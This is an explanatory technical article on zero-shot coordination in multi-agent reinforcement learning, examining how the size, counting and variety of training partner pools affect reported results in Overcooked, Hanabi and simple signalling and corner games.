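# How partner population size and composition affect zero-shot coordination results

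## How a zero-shot coordination score is produced

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that cooperates well with a partner it has never encountered. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers study it mostly in small games whose players share a single score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) motivated the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which have to deal with one another in traffic without having trained together. Papers in the field usually give each method a number and rank the methods by it. Producing that number involves a series of experimental choices, each of which can change the result.

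### Why practice with oneself is not enough

Two cooks walking towards each other in a narrow kitchen can pass equally well if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Suppose the first cook has only practised with a copy of itself and settled on the left, while the second has practised with its own copy and settled on the right. Each can pass its copy, but when the two cooks meet, they step towards the same wall and block each other. Both are competent, but they follow different conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing a task, and it succeeds only if the partner follows a compatible one.

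In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. It has no reason to avoid arbitrary choices, because its copy always makes the same ones. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns the full point with its copy. Two agents from separate training runs have only a one-in-nine chance of settling on the same lever, so their expected score together is about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one a stranger can single out, but an agent that maximises its self-play score will never choose it.

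Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go but is weak at zero-shot coordination. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the difference between competition and cooperation. An opponent's departure from best play only helps the agent in a two-player contest, whereas the same unexpected behavior from a partner in a cooperative game hurts both players.

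Agents can fail with new partners because their conventions clash or because they face unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even reveals the animal, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He doesn't need to agree on a convention with Alice, but if his training partner only ever pressed the third button, he has never seen the other bulbs lit and may guess badly. A low score with new partners can therefore mean that the agent learned a convention that clashes with its partner's, or that it saw too few of the game's situations in training.

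### The two games

Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a research environment that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a grid, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it faces. The five classic layouts, or kitchen maps, pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, they must travel around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can produce a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient but non-obvious plan is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. *Unifying Partner and Environment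 Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses all five layouts with simulated partners and two of them with people.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players that Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. A player may use one of eight shared tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good teams use conventions that give hints extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that really means "play your leftmost card". A partner from another training run would think the hint was about blue cards. Scoring also varies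 between studies. Under the published rules, a team that loses its three lives scores zero, but much of the earlier research credited it with the cards it had already played.

### Training the cooperator

To remedy self-play's weakness, experimenters usually assemble a varied set of simulated partners (the training pool) and then train one new agent (the cooperator) to coordinate with all of them.

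Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe a simple way to fill the pool in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents in self-play, changing only the training seed, the random number that fixes an agent's initial weights and experience. The agents trained separately, so they could arrive at different conventions. The team used three checkpoints, or saved copies, of each agent: the untrained version, the version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished one. The pool therefore contained beginners as well as experts. Its size is 32 if you count training runs and 96 if you count every saved copy. At this stage, the experimenter decides how many partners to train, how to make them differ and which checkpoints to keep.

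Next the experimenter freezes the pool, so the partners keep playing but stop learning, and the cooperator has to adapt to them. If all the agents keep learning together, as in an older scheme called population play, they have an incentive to drift towards the same way of playing, which reduces the pool's variety. Not every method freezes its partners, however.

The cooperator then plays many games with partners drawn from the pool. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, whose method has language models write the partners as short programs, state the standard objective as an average:

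$$\max_{C}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(C, P_k)$$

Here *C* is the cooperator, *P*ₖ is partner number *k*, and *K* is the number of partner policies in the pool. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. *J* is the total reward the cooperator and a partner can expect to earn together in a game, with later rewards counting slightly less.

Training a cooperator to maximise its average reward across the pool can leave it poor at coordinating with uncommon partners. If nine of ten partners pass on the left, a cooperator that always passes on the left already collects 90 per cent of the available reward, and learning to coordinate with the tenth can add only the remaining 10 per cent. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore draw difficult partners more often. Taken to the extreme, their scheme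 would train the cooperator to raise the lowest *J* in the pool instead of the average.

A cooperator with memory can do better than always passing on the left by watching which way the partner leans and following. "Zero-shot" rules out shared practice before the test, and in the usual setting the cooperator's weights stay fixed during it, but the cooperator can still react to what it sees within a game. For this reason, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, recommend that its actions depend on the history of the episode. The choice of network architecture therefore partly determines whether the cooperator can make use of a varied partner pool at all.

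Six methods recur in the comparisons, and they differ mainly in where the practice partners come from:

- Fictitious co-play (FCP) is the scheme of Strouse and colleagues: self-play agents from different seeds, plus their checkpoints.
- Maximum entropy population training (MEP), from Zhao and colleagues, pays partners a bonus when the pool's average behaviour spreads over many actions, then favours difficult partners in the second stage.
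- Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi), from Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, rewards a pool for producing different sequences of play and trains the cooperator alongside it.
- Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), from Yu and colleagues, gives partners private preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes over onions, that the game's own reward does not contain.
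- Cooperative open-ended learning (COLE), from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, grows its population step by step and trains each new agent with an emphasis on partners that are hard to cooperate with.
- E3T, from Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, needs no pool: the cooperator practises with a copy of itself that mixes in random actions, and learns to predict its partner's next move.

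### Testing the cooperator

After training, the experimenter chooses test partners. Testing with people is the most direct option and the most expensive. A common substitute is the human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. Other experimenters use self-play agents from seeds kept out of the training pool, agents that act at random, hand-written programs, or cooperators trained by rival methods. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates partners automatically and selects a varied subset. If the test partners are produced the same way as the training pool, they are new to the cooperator but similar to many it trained with, so the test is milder than the word "unseen" suggests.

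The experimenter must then fix the length and number of games and who starts where. Carroll and colleagues ran episodes of 400 time steps and averaged 100 of them. Strouse and colleagues ran 540 steps, with ten episodes for each pairing of cooperator and partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), which uses the newer game that Gessler and colleagues designed, reports 1,024 games per pairing. Starting positions matter wherever the two cooks have different jobs, as in Forced Coordination, so a careful experimenter runs each pairing again with the positions swapped. Units also vary. Carroll and colleagues add up reward, at 20 points a soup, while Strouse and colleagues count deliveries, so ten soups appear as 200 in one paper and as 10 in the other.

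The experimenter then has to summarize a large table of results, with entries for every episode, partner, layout and training seed. Strouse and colleagues, for instance, averaged over all five layouts for their headline comparison and reported each layout separately in an appendix. Such an average can hide a small deficit in four layouts if there is a large lead in the fifth.

### What the number measures

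The simplest figure is the self-play score, the reward that agents earn with their training partners. It measures skill at the game but not how well agents coordinate with new partners.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Within a single method, the experimenter trains the same algorithm with *S* different seeds and arranges the pairs' scores in a square grid, with a row for each first player's run and a column for each second player's. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the method's self-play score as the mean of the diagonal and its cross-play score as the mean of the other *S*(*S* − 1) cells. In the narrow-kitchen problem, for example, two of four runs might learn to go left and two to go right. If passing scores 1 and blocking scores 0, every diagonal cell holds a 1, but only four of the other twelve cells pair runs that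 learned the same side. The self-play score is then 1 and the cross-play score is 0.33. A gap between the two scores is a common sign that agents depend on arbitrary conventions.

If all four runs had learned to pass on the left, the gap would vanish, but each agent would still block a stranger who passes on the right. Cross-play within a method fits the strict version of the problem, in which independent designers agree only on an algorithm. Cross-play between methods, such as pairing an FCP cooperator with an MEP cooperator, removes that agreement and is closer to what most people mean by meeting a stranger.

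For a fixed set of test partners, papers mostly report mean return, the total reward per episode averaged over the partners. Worst-case return is the cooperator's return with the partner it does worst with. Teiletche and colleagues find that partner separately for each training run, then average the worst-case returns over runs. Averaging each partner's return over runs first and then taking the lowest average never gives a lower figure, and often gives a higher one.

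Both figures ignore how much reward a given partner makes possible. Nobody serves many soups with a partner who wanders about at random. Best-response proximity, or BR-Prox, which Wang and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by dividing the cooperator's score with a partner by the score of an agent trained specially for that partner:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(C, P) = \frac{J(C, P)}{J(\text{BR}(P), P)}$$

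BR(*P*), the "best response" to *P*, is a specialist agent trained to play with *P*. A value of 0.8 means that the cooperator got 80 per cent of the specialist's score. The specialist may fall short of the true optimum, in which case the ratio overstates how close the cooperator is to optimal and can even exceed 1. Wang and colleagues combine the ratios across partners by taking the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half.

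The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as this invented example shows. Two methods are each tested with the same four partners. Ratios to the specialist's score are in brackets.

| Test partner | Specialist | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong expert | 240 | 216 (0.90) | 144 (0.60) |
| Expert | 200 | 160 (0.80) | 132 (0.66) |
| Intermediate | 100 | 40 (0.40) | 80 (0.80) |
| Beginner | 40 | 8 (0.20) | 36 (0.90) |
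| Mean return | | 106 | 98 |
| BR-Prox, interquartile mean | | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Method A has the higher mean return because it does well with the two experts, who account for most of the available points. Method B has the higher BR-Prox because it achieves a decent share of the best possible return with every partner. Both rankings are correct. A is the better choice for making the most soup with this particular group of partners, but B is probably better for someone who wants an assistant that is useful to any partner it is paired with.

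Worst-case return also favours B, by 36 to 8. BR-Prox favours B without counting A's failure with the beginner, because with four partners the interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest ratios. Even if method A had scored zero with the beginner, its BR-Prox would still be 0.60.

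## What happens when the training pool grows

A cooperator that trains with more partners should encounter more conventions and therefore do better with new partners. Experiments mostly support this for the first few partners added. After that the gains shrink, and in one set of experiments 15 partners gave lower scores than eight. Where the gains stop varies widely between studies, partly because researchers count partners differently.

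### What counts as one partner

Strouse and colleagues saved three copies of the agent from each of 32 training runs, and they give the size of their FCP pool as 32 rather than 96. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained 12 agents and also kept three checkpoints of each, but they called the result a 36-policy population. Their published figure is slightly larger than Strouse's, but their pool is little more than a third of the size when both are counted the same way.

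Other researchers who use FCP tend to count every policy. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for generating new partners throughout training, lists 96 agents in the original FCP pool and about 110 in its own version. Teiletche and colleagues list 12 partners for FCP, from four runs with three checkpoints each, and four partners for every other method they tested.

The ambiguity matters most for the ZSC-Eval benchmark, in which Wang and colleagues compare pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners. They do not state whether those figures include checkpoints. The table shows both readings, assuming three checkpoints per run.

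| Pool | Training runs | Policies in the pool | Size as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, FCP | 32 | 96 | 32 |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| Teiletche and colleagues, FCP | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Wang and colleagues, largest FCP pool | 12 or 36 | 36 or 108 | 36 |

The largest pool in ZSC-Eval may therefore be much smaller than the original FCP pool or slightly larger. Readers cannot tell from the published numbers whether FCP still improves at its original pool size.

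Even a careful count of runs can overstate the variety in a pool. Teiletche and colleagues trained five pools of four self-play agents for a game in which two players score by meeting at one of four landmarks. The pools covered 2.8 landmarks on average. One covered all four, but in another, all four agents had settled on the same landmark, so the cooperator had only one convention to learn from.

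Adding checkpoints to such a pool triples the number of policies, but the checkpoints mostly behave like less skilled versions of the finished agents. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues' cooperators averaged a reward of 63 with unfamiliar partners after training with four finished agents, and 41 after training with the same four plus their checkpoints. Rewards varied too much between runs (standard deviations of 65 and 52) to show that the checkpoints did harm, but there is no sign that the larger pool helped.

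Some partners in a pool may never have learned the game. *ROTATE* reports this problem with BRDiv, a method that rewards partners for being incompatible with one another. In populations larger than three or four, often only two or three agents learned to score well with their own copies and the others scored nothing, so a pool of ten could contain only three usable partners.

A pool can be measured by counting conventions instead of agents. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) pairs every partner in a pool with every other, groups partners whose scores follow a similar pattern, and treats each group as one convention. In one version of training, the program picks a convention at random and then a partner who follows it, so that common conventions don't crowd out rare ones. Counting conventions comes closer to measuring what the cooperator has to learn, but the experimenter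 still has to choose the number of groups.

### Where the gains level off

The earliest of these size experiments, from 2022, used population play, so it had no frozen pool or separate cooperator. The researchers trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents and scored each population by having some of its members play with members of another.

They used four games: Overcooked, team capture the flag, a traffic game in which eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding, and a harvesting game in which six players share apples that stop growing back if the players pick too many. For capture the flag, they also trained populations of 16. They measured variety as the chance that two agents drawn at random would choose different actions in the same situation. Variety rose with population size in every game, even though nothing in the training rewarded agents for being different.

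Rewards did not follow the same pattern. In the harvesting and traffic games, agents from populations of eight did no better than agents trained by self-play. In Overcooked and capture the flag, larger populations produced stronger agents, but most of the improvement came between one agent and two. We would expect that step to be the largest, because it is when agents first practise with anyone other than themselves. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of going from, say, 12 partners to 24. The measure of variety also has a weakness, because it treats two agents as different if they walk to the same onion by different routes.

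ZSC-Eval comes closer to the usual zero-shot setting. Wang and colleagues trained cooperators with FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP on pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners. For COLE, whose population grows during training, they used sizes of 25, 50 and 75. They tested in nine Overcooked kitchens with five training seeds. Each kitchen had 20 or 30 generated test partners, and they ran 50 games with each partner and scored the results by BR-Prox.

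Scores generally rose with pool size, but clearly only in the three kitchens with several recipes. In the six ordinary kitchens, which resemble those in most published comparisons, tripling the pool made little visible difference. FCP and COLE gained nothing from the last increase in pool size, from 24 partners to 36 for FCP and from 50 to 75 for COLE. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both methods lacking an explicit mechanism for making additional partners different from the existing ones.

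Wang and colleagues split the test partners at the median self-play score and found that a larger training pool helped less with the stronger half than with the weaker half. Testing the same cooperators with only the stronger partners would have shown a smaller effect of pool size.

Teiletche and colleagues found that the average levelled off much earlier, at four partners. They trained Overcooked cooperators with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners in a single large kitchen. Each partner was a program that followed a written description of a style of play, such as concentrating on filling pots. For each size, they generated five separate pools and trained one cooperator on each, so that the results would reflect luck in both writing the partners and training.

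Adding the fourth partner raised the average reward with strangers by 34 per cent, and further partners added little. The variety of the written descriptions, measured by the distance between the texts' numerical representations, also rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four and then levelled off. Four partners may be enough here because the kitchen offers only a few jobs to divide, and because each program follows a different description by design. Four self-play agents might not be enough, because they often duplicate one another.

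### The partner the cooperator does worst with

Teiletche and colleagues also report how the worst-case reward changes with pool size. They used four hand-written test partners. One only fetches onions and fills the pot. Another loads onions and starts the pot but never serves. The third only fetches a dish and delivers soup, and the fourth only waits at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it.

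A cooperator that has learned only to serve fails with a partner who also only serves, because neither cooks. With one or two practice partners, every cooperator failed in roughly this way, earning about zero reward with at least one test partner in all five runs. With three or more, the worst-case reward rose sharply, to an average of up to 39.

The gain in worst-case reward is a better argument for larger pools than the gain in average reward. A third or fourth practice partner may resemble only one of the unfamiliar partners in the test, but if that partner was the only one the cooperator could not help, the worst-case reward rises above zero. The average reward changes less because it also includes the partners the cooperator could already work with.

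However, the worst-case figures vary widely between runs. In Teiletche and colleagues' main Overcooked comparison, which used pools of four, the worst-case reward averaged 31 with a standard deviation of 45 over five runs. Because the reward cannot fall below zero, one or two very good runs must account for much of that average. An agent trained with four partners could therefore succeed with every stranger, but did not do so reliably.

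### A larger pool with lower scores

The clearest decline comes from Hanabi. Large pools need a lot of memory there because each partner is normally a complete neural network with its own store of past games. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tried to run MEP and TrajeDi on the five-player game with 128 gigabytes of memory and 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, and could fit only one partner.

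Hui and colleagues' method, ScaPT, represents all the partners with one network. The partners share most of it, but each has a small output module that selects its actions. An extra term in the training objective pushes the modules towards different actions in the same situation. They then moved MEP and TrajeDi onto this shared design and trained all three methods with 2, 5, 8 and 15 partners, using four seeds for each. The partners learned alongside the cooperator rather than being frozen.

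The table gives scores out of 25 for cross-play within each method and for play with 40 outside partners from four ordinary self-play methods.

| Partners | Test | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Within method | 6.08 ± 1.86 | 8.13 ± 2.11 | 7.88 ± 1.72 |
| 2 | Outside | 3.71 ± 0.60 | 7.08 ± 1.62 | 6.18 ± 1.53 |
| 5 | Within method | 9.91 ± 1.48 | 9.51 ± 1.64 | 11.07 ± 1.65 |
| 5 | Outside | 8.38 ± 0.75 | 8.84 ± 0.93 | 11.35 ± 0.58 |
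| 8 | Within method | 9.04 ± 0.44 | 10.98 ± 0.33 | 10.61 ± 0.93 |
| 8 | Outside | 9.86 ± 1.73 | 10.48 ± 1.60 | 11.39 ± 1.60 |
| 15 | Within method | 8.98 ± 0.87 | 6.78 ± 0.37 | 8.40 ± 0.83 |
| 15 | Outside | 9.01 ± 1.65 | 8.25 ± 1.09 | 9.10 ± 1.81 |

Increasing the number of practice partners from two to five raised scores with outside partners by 4.67 points for TrajeDi, 1.76 for MEP and 5.17 for ScaPT. (Hui and colleagues give these gains as 3.83, 1.38 and 3.19 in their text, but those are the differences between the within-method rows of their table.) Going from five to eight added about another 1.5 points for TrajeDi and MEP and almost nothing for ScaPT. With 15, all three methods scored lower than with eight.

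The early rise is well supported for TrajeDi and ScaPT, whose ranges of outside scores at two and five partners do not overlap, but less so for MEP, whose ranges do overlap. The evidence from outside scores is much weaker beyond five partners, because the ranges overlap for every method between five and eight partners and between eight and 15. On outside scores alone, the decline at 15 could be chance.

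The within-method scores are stronger evidence that a larger pool can reduce coordination. When the pool grew from eight partners to 15, MEP's score fell from 10.98 to 6.78 and ScaPT's from 10.61 to 8.40, and the ranges do not overlap for either method. MEP's cooperators coordinated with each other less well after training with 15 partners than after training with two. From five partners to eight, TrajeDi's outside score rose but its within-method score slipped, so its best pool size is eight on the first measure and five on the second.

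The ranking of the methods also depends on pool size. MEP has the highest outside score with two partners, while ScaPT has the highest with five, eight and 15. Five is the only size at which ScaPT's range does not overlap either rival's.

Comparing methods at different pool sizes can exaggerate the gap between them. Under a fixed memory limit, Hui and colleagues compared ScaPT's best outside score, 11.39 with eight partners, to MEP's 6.69 with one partner, a lead of 4.70 points. When both methods use eight partners, ScaPT leads by 0.91. Most of the 4.70-point lead therefore comes from fitting more partners into memory. This helps someone with one server, but it isn't evidence that ScaPT produces much better partners than MEP.

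Hui and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number where the two meet. They used tables with 10 to 100 rows and pools of 2 to 30 partners. On the bigger tables, ScaPT's cross-play scores recovered as its pool grew, but MEP's and TrajeDi's did not. Adding partners helped only when the new partners covered more of the table.

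### What else changes with the size

When a pool grows, the experimenter must also decide how much practice to give the cooperator. If total practice stays the same, the cooperator spends less time with each partner. Increasing it gives the larger pool a second advantage, because the cooperator gets more practice as well as more partners.

Wang and colleagues trained their FCP, MEP and TrajeDi cooperators for longer when the pool was larger: 50 million steps with 12 partners, 80 million with 24 and 100 million with 36. From 12 to 36 partners, total training doubled, while training per partner fell by a third, from about 4.2 million steps to 2.8 million. Some of the gains from larger pools may therefore come from longer training. FCP did no better with 36 partners than with 24, despite 25 per cent more training. This is harder to attribute to too little training, although training per partner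 did fall.

Hui and colleagues trained every model for 500 epochs (rounds of training) regardless of the number of partners. With 15 partners, each partner's share of the training was about half what it was with eight. Scores may have been lower with 15 partners because the cooperator or its partners needed longer to learn, in which case the best pool size would rise with the amount of training. A run with 15 partners and twice the training would help settle this.

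Teiletche and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed by using copies to fill every pool to eight partners. A pool with one distinct partner, for example, contained eight copies of it. The cooperators with more distinct partners had less practice with each and still did better, so longer training cannot explain the improvement. This is the cleanest of the designs, though it covers only small pools and one kitchen.

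One experiment found no levelling off. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on recorded games between partners and specialists trained to play with them. The network learns to predict what the specialist would do. In Coordination Ring, the transformer's score rose from 29.1 with 12 partners to 33.7 with 24 and 38.3 with 36, two equal increases. A simpler imitation learner, trained for comparison, rose from 15.3 to 21.5 and then 26.2.

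This result is not directly comparable to FCP's plateau. CooT's normal procedure adds recorded games with each new partner, so the network may be benefiting from more data as well as more variety. In testing, CooT plays a series of games with the same partner and consults its record of the earlier ones, which is easier than zero-shot coordination. The size comparison also used only three seeds and one kitchen. Still, it shows that gains in Overcooked don't always stop at 24 partners, even in a kitchen with a single recipe.

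Sriraman and colleagues varied the number of adaptive partners, each of which can follow some conventions but not others. Their cooperator practises with these as well as with partners that have one fixed convention. Adding adaptive partners helped substantially at first and then brought diminishing returns. The point at which returns diminished, and therefore the best pool size, depended on both the game and the statistical technique they used to sort partners into conventions.

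Some methods require too much computation to test with large populations. CoMeDi, which Teiletche and colleagues also used as a baseline, adds partners one at a time and trains each new partner to coordinate badly with the existing partner it is most compatible with. The computation required grows with the square of the population size. The *ROTATE* experiments limited CoMeDi to ten partners because larger populations exceeded the available time, so the results don't show whether its performance had plateaued.

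### Where each curve bends

The table below lists the experiments with reported pool sizes. Their results don't form a single curve because the pools contain different kinds of partners. Teiletche and colleagues' average levels off at four partners, which are programs with deliberately different jobs. In ZSC-Eval, FCP levels off at 24 self-play agents, which may include near-duplicates and perhaps checkpoints. A toy game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) extends the range to 75 partners and is more useful for explaining why the gains shrink.

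| Experiment | Game | Sizes tried | Measure | Where the curve flattens or falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained populations, 2022 | Overcooked, capture the flag | 1, 2, 4, 8; also 16 in capture the flag | Reward; match results in capture the flag | Most of the gain comes between 1 and 2 |
| Co-trained populations, 2022 | Harvesting, traffic | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Reward | Flat throughout |
| Wang and colleagues, FCP | Overcooked, nine kitchens | 12, 24, 36 | BR-Prox | No gain after 24 |
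| Wang and colleagues, COLE | Overcooked, nine kitchens | 25, 50, 75 | BR-Prox | No gain after 50 |
| Hui and colleagues | Five-player Hanabi | 2, 5, 8, 15 | Score with outside partners | ScaPT flattens after 5; all three methods are lower at 15 than at 8, with overlapping ranges |
| Hui and colleagues | Five-player Hanabi | 2, 5, 8, 15 | Within-method cross-play | TrajeDi and ScaPT peak at 5 and MEP at 8; MEP and ScaPT fall clearly at 15 |
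| Teiletche and colleagues | Overcooked, one large kitchen | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 distinct partners | Average reward | Flattens after 4 |
| Teiletche and colleagues | Overcooked, one large kitchen | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 distinct partners | Worst-case reward | About zero up to 2, then a sharp rise from 3 |
| Wang, Chuang and colleagues | Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 12, 24, 36 | Average score | No flattening up to 36 |

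## Why larger pools give diminishing returns

Adding a partner to a large pool can improve results less than adding one to a small pool, for three reasons. The new partner may follow a convention that the pool already contains, in which case the remedy is more varied partners. If its convention is new, the cooperator may still fail to adapt to it, and the remedy is a better cooperator. The new partner also takes practice time away from the others unless the experimenter lengthens training.

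### Repeated conventions

Suppose a game has *K* equally common conventions and each training run settles on one of them at random. (*K* counts conventions here, not partners.) A single partner misses any particular convention with probability 1 − 1/*K*. If the runs are independent, *N* partners all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)ᴺ. The share of conventions we should expect to find in the pool is therefore

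$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}$$

In a game where Alice sees one of four numbers and sends Bob one of four signals, she can assign a different signal to each number in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so *K* is 24. The last column of the table gives the chance of missing a convention that arises in only 2 per cent of training runs, so it drops the assumption that conventions are equally common.

| Partners | Conventions expected, out of 24 | Share covered | Chance of missing a 2 per cent convention |
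|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.9 | 29% | 0.85 |
| 16 | 11.9 | 49% | 0.72 |
| 32 | 17.9 | 74% | 0.52 |
| 64 | 22.4 | 93% | 0.27 |

The first eight partners add about seven conventions, while the last 32 add fewer than five. Collecting all 24 takes about 91 partners on average, because towards the end almost every new partner uses a convention already in the pool. Rare conventions are even harder to collect. A pool of 32 is more likely than not to lack the convention that 2 per cent of partners use, and a pool needs 149 partners for a 95 per cent chance of including it.

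This is an illustrative model, not a measurement, and it doesn't show whether a gap in the pool will affect the scores. If the test partners come from the same training method as the pool, only about one in fifty follows the rare convention, so leaving it out of the pool barely changes the average. The worst-case return could still fall to zero, and people might follow that convention far more often than self-play agents do.

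Partners in a pool can end up behaving almost identically. Hui and colleagues showed this in two-player Hanabi by removing the part of their training objective that pushes partners towards different actions. The partners soon chose the same action in nearly every situation, so the pool effectively contained only one partner. The cooperator still scored well with them during training, but its cross-play scores fell. These partners share most of a single neural network, so they may converge more easily than partners trained separately.

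Separate training doesn't guarantee variety. Wang and colleagues compared MEP populations that differed in their random seeds, training settings and network designs, and found that they had learned similar behaviour. MEP rewards partners for varied actions, so this result suggests that such rewards may not produce varied behaviour.

### Different behaviour, same response

Partners can also differ in ways that don't change how the cooperator should respond. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call these "superficial differences". For example, the same response suits two agents who fetch the same onion by different routes, so practising with the second adds little.

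The researchers found such a pool in a game where two players earn a reward by meeting at one of four corners. A rival training method had produced four partners, but several headed for the same corner and two corners had no partner heading for them. A cooperator trained with these partners would get no practice meeting anyone at those two corners.

They also gave each pool a diversity score, which is high when every partner does well with its own best response and badly with the best responses to other partners. The score correlated with how well cooperators trained with that pool did with hand-written partners, at 0.77 in the corner game and 0.80 in a game about collecting objects. Pools all had four partners in the corner game and six in the collecting game, so pool size cannot explain the correlation. Partner skill might explain some of it, because the diversity score also rises when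 partners play well.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect in Overcooked. They trained 176 candidate test partners for the Coordination Ring layout and selected groups of 2 to 15. Groups chosen for varied partner behavior required less varied responses from a cooperator than groups of the same size chosen for varied responses. The number of partners that behave differently therefore overstates how much a cooperator can learn from them.

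In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) address how many partners would be enough by defining a minimum coverage set. A coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any one policy would leave some partner without a best response.

An ideal training pool contains one partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set. A cooperator that learns all these policies, and can tell which one to use with a new partner, needs no more training partners. The set contains four policies in the corner game, one for each corner, and six in a game where two players must collect three objects together, one for each order of collection. In a simple game with three actions, it contains three.

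Even these small sets are hard to complete. In the three-action game, two methods that reward partners for being incompatible found only two of the three responses, while the paper's own method, L-BRDiv, found all three. In the collecting game, L-BRDiv found five of the six responses in three of four training runs and four in the remaining run, still more than the competing methods found. Scores could therefore level off while the pool still lacks an important response.

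A variant of the corner game shows that returns can diminish even when no two partners are the same. The corners are A, B, C and D. The players earn 10 if both go to A or both go to B, and 8 if both go to C or both go to D. They earn 6 if one goes to A or B and the other goes to C or D. The remaining combinations, A with B and C with D, earn nothing.

Suppose that partners choose the four corners equally often and that the cooperator can see where its partner is heading. From the game's rewards we can work out the average score as the cooperator learns to go to more corners:

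| Corners the cooperator can go to | Average reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | |
| A, B | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| A, B, C | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 9.0 | 0.5 |

Each step adds a response that the cooperator needs, but the later ones add much less reward. A cooperator that has learned only A and B already earns 6 of the possible 8 with a partner that goes to C. This also helps explain why only L-BRDiv found all four corners. The other two methods reward incompatibility, and a partner heading for C is fairly compatible with a cooperator heading for A.

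The minimum coverage set is harder to apply to Overcooked, where "every possible partner" includes beginners, partners who act at random and partners who hesitate for a moment before serving. Each may have a slightly different best response, so an exact set could be enormous. The policies in a much smaller set might earn nearly the same reward, which would fit the early plateau in Teiletche and colleagues' experiment.

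### Cooperators that do not adapt

A pool can contain every convention and still produce a poor cooperator. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* demonstrates this with a signaling game that Alice and Bob play for 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees one of four numbers at random and sends one of four signals, and Bob either guesses the number or declines to guess. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1 point, and declining scores 0. Bob then learns the true number, so he can gradually work out what Alice's signals mean.

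The rules let us calculate what different Bobs would earn, assuming that each number is equally likely and that Alice never changes her signals:

- If Bob already knows Alice's convention, he earns all 16 points.
- If he always assumes the same convention and Alice's is a random one of the 24, he interprets one signal in four correctly on average. He loses half a point a round, or 8 points a game.
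- If he never guesses, he earns 0.
- If he declines the first time he sees each signal and remembers its meaning afterwards, he earns about 12.

Bob does best by memorising the convention when the pool has only one, but when it has many, he does far better by remembering what each new Alice does. To do this, he has to learn to guess and to remember at the same time, because guessing lowers his score until he can remember, and remembering doesn't help until he guesses. A Bob who always declines to guess can get stuck, because most small changes to his behaviour lower his score.

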